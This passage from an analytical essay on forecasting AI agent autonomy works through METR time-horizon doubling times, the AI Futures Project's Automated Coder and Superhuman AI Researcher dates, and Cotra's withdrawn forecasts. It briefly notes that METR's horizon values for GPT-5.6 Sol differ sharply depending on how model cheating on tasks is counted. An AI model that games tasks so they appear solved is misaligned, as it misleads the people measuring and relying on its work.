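*D* is the doubling time and *G* is the gap. A gap of 32 means an agent needs a 32-hour horizon on test tasks before it can do one hour of real work with the same reliability.

### From 40 hours to a work year

Suppose the best models had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026. That is an assumed value, though it fits the index-based estimates that Naam discusses, which imply 35 to 53 hours for OpenAI's models. A work month is 167 hours and a work year about 2,000. The two doubling times below are the 3.6 months reported in November and METR's long-run figure of 196 days:

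| Target | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, tests only | 2.1 | 7 months (April 2027) | 13 months (October 2027) |
| Work year, tests only | 5.6 | 20 months (May 2028) | 36 months (September 2029) |
| Work month, 32-fold gap | 7.1 | 25 months (October 2028) | 45 months (mid-2030) |
| Work year, 32-fold gap | 10.6 | 38 months (November 2029) | 69 months (mid-2032) |

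A 32-fold gap is five doublings, so it adds 18 months at the faster rate and 32 at the slower one. These figures assume that performance on real work improves as fast as test results do. One fit to OpenAI's logs gave an estimated doubling time of five months for real work. At that rate, an agent with a real horizon of 1.25 hours (40 hours divided by 32) would need 35 months to reach a horizon of one work month, so the gap would add 28 months instead of 18.

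Even the slow column gives an earlier date than the long-run trend did. In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa puts the one-month horizon in 2030 on that trend, while the table puts it in October 2027. The dates differ because the table starts from a horizon of 40 hours, which is far above the long-run line. A forecaster who applies the slow doubling time from there keeps all of the recent fast growth and assumes only that it stops now.

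As with the forecast from TH1, an error in the starting horizon changes the forecast less than an error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate. Starting from 11.3 hours, METR's strictest count for GPT-5.6 Sol, would add six and a half months to the forecast.

The choice of target horizon is mostly a matter of judgement. In 2025, METR's threshold for serious concern was a 50% horizon of 40 hours, which on these numbers models have already passed. If autonomy instead requires a three-year horizon, it would arrive 7.2 doublings, or 26 months, later. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings if the success curve has a slope of 0.6.

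Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon does not double how much of the work AI can take over. An agent may need half as many interventions from people, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. So no particular horizon marks the point where the human work disappears, and predicting when AI will reach a one-year horizon does not by itself predict a change that an employer would notice. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) project METR's horizons forward at a doubling time of 129 days to ask when companies might build software instead of buying it. They call the result an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do.

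### If the doublings speed up

So far every doubling of the time horizon has taken the same time. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that this can't last. An AI that could do everything people can do would not fail at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so at some point the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially.

A simple version makes each doubling take a fixed multiple *r* of the time the previous one took. The wait for *n* doublings is then

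$$T = D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

With a first doubling of 3.6 months, the waits are:

| Target | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, tests only | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Work year, tests only | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| Work year, 32-fold gap | 24 months | 38 months | 63 months |

The assumption about doubling times hardly affects the date for the nearest target but moves the date for the furthest by more than three years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 36 months in total. The horizon then becomes infinite in September 2029, so the choice of target no longer matters much.

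Past data can't determine the value of *r*. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.5 times on TH1.1. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have halved. METR's measured doubling time did fall by about half, from 196 days for the trend since 2019 to 89 days for the trend since 2024. But with so few models, a single jump to a faster steady rate, for example when reasoning models arrived, would look much the same.

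### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has built the best-known model of this kind. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition compares a company with only AI coders to one with only human coders, so the AI doesn't have to be able to do every task a person can.

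To estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters choose the 80% horizon they think it would need. The model then calculates how much effective compute is needed to reach that horizon. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. The model also accounts for AI speeding up the research that improves those algorithms.

A parameter called the Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor plays roughly the same role as *r*, but applies to effective compute instead of calendar time. According to Kwa, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on it.

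According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's leaders, moved his median date in April from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had used a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

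A calculation that assumes steady growth shows roughly how large these changes are. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, and the target of three work years is 12.3 doublings above that. At 5.5 months per doubling, reaching it takes 68 months, until late 2031. Cutting the doubling time to 4 months makes the date a year and a half earlier, and lowering the target to one work year makes it another six months earlier, in September 2029. Kokotajlo's medians are one to two years earlier than these dates, presumably because growth speeds up in his version of the model.

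Opus 4.6 showed that models were improving fast, which is a reason to raise the starting horizon or shorten the doubling time. It is less obvious why it should also lower the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. One possible reason is that Opus 4.6 seemed more useful than its horizon suggested, which would mean that models with a given horizon are more useful than Kokotajlo had thought. But a forecaster who changes the starting horizon, the doubling time and the target in response to the same model may be counting one piece of evidence three times.

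### How much came from the new task list?

The AI Futures Project listed the switch to TH1.1 among its reasons for the April change, and the faster TH1.1 trend among its reasons for the shorter doubling time. The other reasons were results from new models and further analysis of existing models. The project did not say how much each reason contributed.

The published numbers give a rough upper limit on how much of the forecasters' revisions the new task list could explain. In METR's figures for models since 2023, the new list cut the doubling time from 165 days to 131. Multiplying the forecasters' old 5.5 months by the same ratio gives 4.4 months. This reduction of 1.1 months could account for all of Lifland's revision and about three quarters of Kokotajlo's, although the new models would probably have shortened the doubling time too.

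Lifland's case is easier to interpret because the update mentions no reduction in his target. His old median was about six years away. Shortening that wait in proportion to his new doubling time moves the median a little over a year earlier, out of a total shift of about a year and a half. METR's change of tasks may therefore explain up to a year of his revision, mostly by lowering the scores of old models such as GPT-4.

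The revision may still be right, since TH1.1 is the better suite. The forecasters also had evidence that did not depend on METR's tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. The forecasters also judged that events were moving at about 65% of the speed depicted in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028.

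METR published its own forecast in February, a model by Kwa that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures model. The date is later than Lifland's mid-2030, but the two forecasts are for different milestones. Coding is only part of AI research, and a company could stop needing human programmers while people still chose the experiments. Kwa's forecast also came out ten days before METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, the AI model that did much to change views at the AI Futures Project.

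### Replacing the horizon with a speed-up

By August the AI Futures Project was unhappy with basing its dates on time horizons alone. It wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about how much growth will speed up. It added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

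The uplift method, in its simple form, is another exponential. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder:

$$T = 5\,\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21\text{ months}$$

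This method gives May 2028, close to his earlier median. The project team prefers it because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would bring than of the time horizon it would need.

However, the method moves much of the uncertainty from the target to the starting value. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's second trial with open-source developers, as something like a lower bound on the current uplift, while Anthropic's staff survey in April gave an average of 4. With the same formula, the Automated Coder would arrive in 44 months (spring 2030) starting from 1.04, or in 13 months (September 2027) starting from 4. The doubling time is just as uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters more than doubled that figure after correcting for an unusually strong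 model and deferring to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

The revenue method assumes that revenue rises exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. All three methods gave similar dates, which the project's forecasters found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement and became slightly more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between three measurements, because the same people guessed the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model.

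The August update also specified that its dates assume AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government restrictions and no voluntary pause. Earlier forecasts had been vague about this, so an old date and a new one may differ partly because the forecaster was predicting something different.

### The November update

The forecasts moved again less than three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as the point where a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

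Their biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before and that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is multiplying the pace of improvement by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a multiplier that high by November had been less than 4%.

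They then used several methods to get from the 1.7 multiplier to a date. Extending a line through the models' research taste, meaning their skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave a date between July and September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gave mid-2028, and extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation gave late 2027. Finally, they ran the full AI Futures model and kept only the simulations in which AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match a multiplier of 1.2 in May made the dates later.

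The time horizon is missing from this list. In April, the AI Futures Project called METR's coding trend the best individual piece of evidence, but by November its forecast rested mainly on something else. The forecast still depended on benchmarks, and any bias in METR's index estimate towards tasks that are easy to verify could carry over into the new dates.

The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of a factor of 1.3 or 3. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, it multiplies the pace by about 1.2 in the first case and by more than 2 in the second. Hardly anyone would have been surprised by the lower value, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which value is closer to the truth. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much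 of the acceleration, though their analysis does not settle how much AI contributed.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had rushed. They said the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions, and they called their analysis of why the old model had failed highly preliminary. Their uncertainty about that failure seems more serious than a possible calculation error. If the old model gave a probability of under 4% to what they now believe happened, and they don't know why, the simulations they kept may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons. In that case, the later results of those simulations are a poor guide to 2027.

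In his reply, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that forecasters were right to move their dates earlier but that some were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also wondered why people needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at the time. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, which she raised slightly because growth might have sped up.

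METR published TH1.1 two weeks later. Her median was reasonable on the old numbers, as extending a five-hour horizon from the release of Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 shows:

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 21 hours |
| 165 days | TH1, models since 2023 | 27 hours |
| 131 days | TH1.1, models since 2023 | 42 hours |
| 89 days | TH1.1, models since 2024 | 114 hours |

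With a different list of tasks and no new model, her 80th percentile had become roughly the central estimate.

Cotra withdrew the forecast within weeks, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), because of Opus 4.6. She didn't take the model's 12-hour horizon literally, because the confidence interval was so wide, but was more impressed by its results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours at least some of the time, and solved four reliably. Outside the suite, agents had written an imperfect web browser and C compiler from very precise specifications. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if it could be measured.

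It is hard to say whether either forecast was right, because METR's June values for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11, 71 and over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. In the middle of the year, Cotra's original median still looks too high compared with the first value, but it was much too low compared with the other two. A forecast about a time horizon needs to specify the task suite and the rule for cheating as well as the date, so that people can agree on whether it was right.

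Cotra also revisited a more important forecast, her 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. She wrote that she no longer saw any solid trend she could extrapolate to rule out full automation by then. She still considered it much more likely in the following three to five years, because models seemed to lack research judgement and creativity.

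### A year of work without a manager

None of the tasks behind METR's trend up to TH1.1 involved a conversation with another person. That may not matter much for a two-hour bug fix, but people who work on something for three years have a manager who notices when they are going in the wrong direction and colleagues who know things they don't. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets that normal amount of feedback, or could do the whole job with none. He says there is no right answer, because nothing in the suite would distinguish between the two.

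The two readings can give very different estimates of how useful an agent is. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 160 hours and a slope of 0.6, and a project would take a person 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks. On the fitted curve, the agent has a 17% chance of finishing the project alone. It has a 77% chance of getting a 40-hour piece right, so if a manager reviews the work every week, about six of the 25 weeks go wrong at first. If the manager spots each failure and can put the agent back on track, the project gets finished with some delay. The second case assumes that the manager can recognise bad work, which is often the hard part, and that the project divides neatly into week-long pieces.

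Cotra argues that people can divide long projects into parts, and that this may undermine the idea of a time horizon. Several people couldn't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, divides badly because the parts keep affecting one another. A month of work divides fairly well, and people nearly always break a project of several years into smaller pieces for a team. She can think of few year-long tasks that are as indivisible as fixing one bug, though perhaps a mathematician's work on a single conjecture is an example.

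METR counts only serial work towards a task's length, so if most year-long projects are bundles of jobs that take a few weeks each, a suite of true year-long tasks may contain very little of what companies do in a year.

At its extreme, the argument implies that agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some agents would manage the work by assigning pieces to others, and good records would replace a shared memory. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could do far more planning and documentation than a human team would tolerate.

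Tom Cunningham of METR has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need. The two are nearly the same for the tasks METR had used so far, which took up to about 20 hours, but they might be very different for a year of work. If a team could finish in 300 hours a project that would take one person 2,000, it would be only 2.9 doublings beyond a 40-hour horizon, and agents would reach it in 10 months instead of 20. On a graph of one-person hours, progress would appear to speed up sharply, even though the agents were improving at the same rate as before.

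An AI can also have a very long horizon and still be unreliable. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If the 50% horizon is a work year and the 90% horizon is eight hours, the slope of the success curve is 0.28, less than half of the 0.6 typical of METR's suites. With the usual slope, a one-year horizon at 50% would come with a 90% horizon of about a month. An agent with a one-year horizon could therefore be trusted for a month or need checking every day, depending on the slope.

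### What the extrapolation can still rule out

The dates are still useful, though these objections make it hard to say what an agent with a one-year horizon could do. Test tasks are clean and self-contained, which makes them easier than real tasks of the same length, so an agent that fails most week-long test tasks probably can't do a week of ordinary work unsupervised. For work that can't be split into shorter tasks, the date when agents reach a given horizon in tests is a reasonable guess at the earliest date they could do work of that length unaided.

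The earliest date is sooner for work that can be divided into shorter tasks. If 80-hour tasks were enough for a year-long software project, as in Cotra's extreme case, agents starting from 40 hours would need only one doubling, which takes until January 2027. If projects can't be divided at all and the 32-fold gap stays constant, the same starting point and doubling time give November 2029. The disagreement over what counts as a long task therefore changes the forecast by almost three years, far more than any plausible error in the current horizon would.

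With the 32-fold gap, a horizon of one work year is 10.6 doublings away. For it to arrive as late as 2050, each doubling would have to take about 38% longer than the one before, and the last full one would take around six years instead of 3.6 months. That could happen if spending on chips levelled off or if tasks longer than a month were much harder for AI than their length suggests. Nguyen and Fithian showed that, even within the range METR has tested, multiplying the human time by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. But doubling times have been getting shorter in METR's data so far, so someone who expects 2050 needs a reason to think that the trend will reverse or that a longer horizon will never amount to autonomy.
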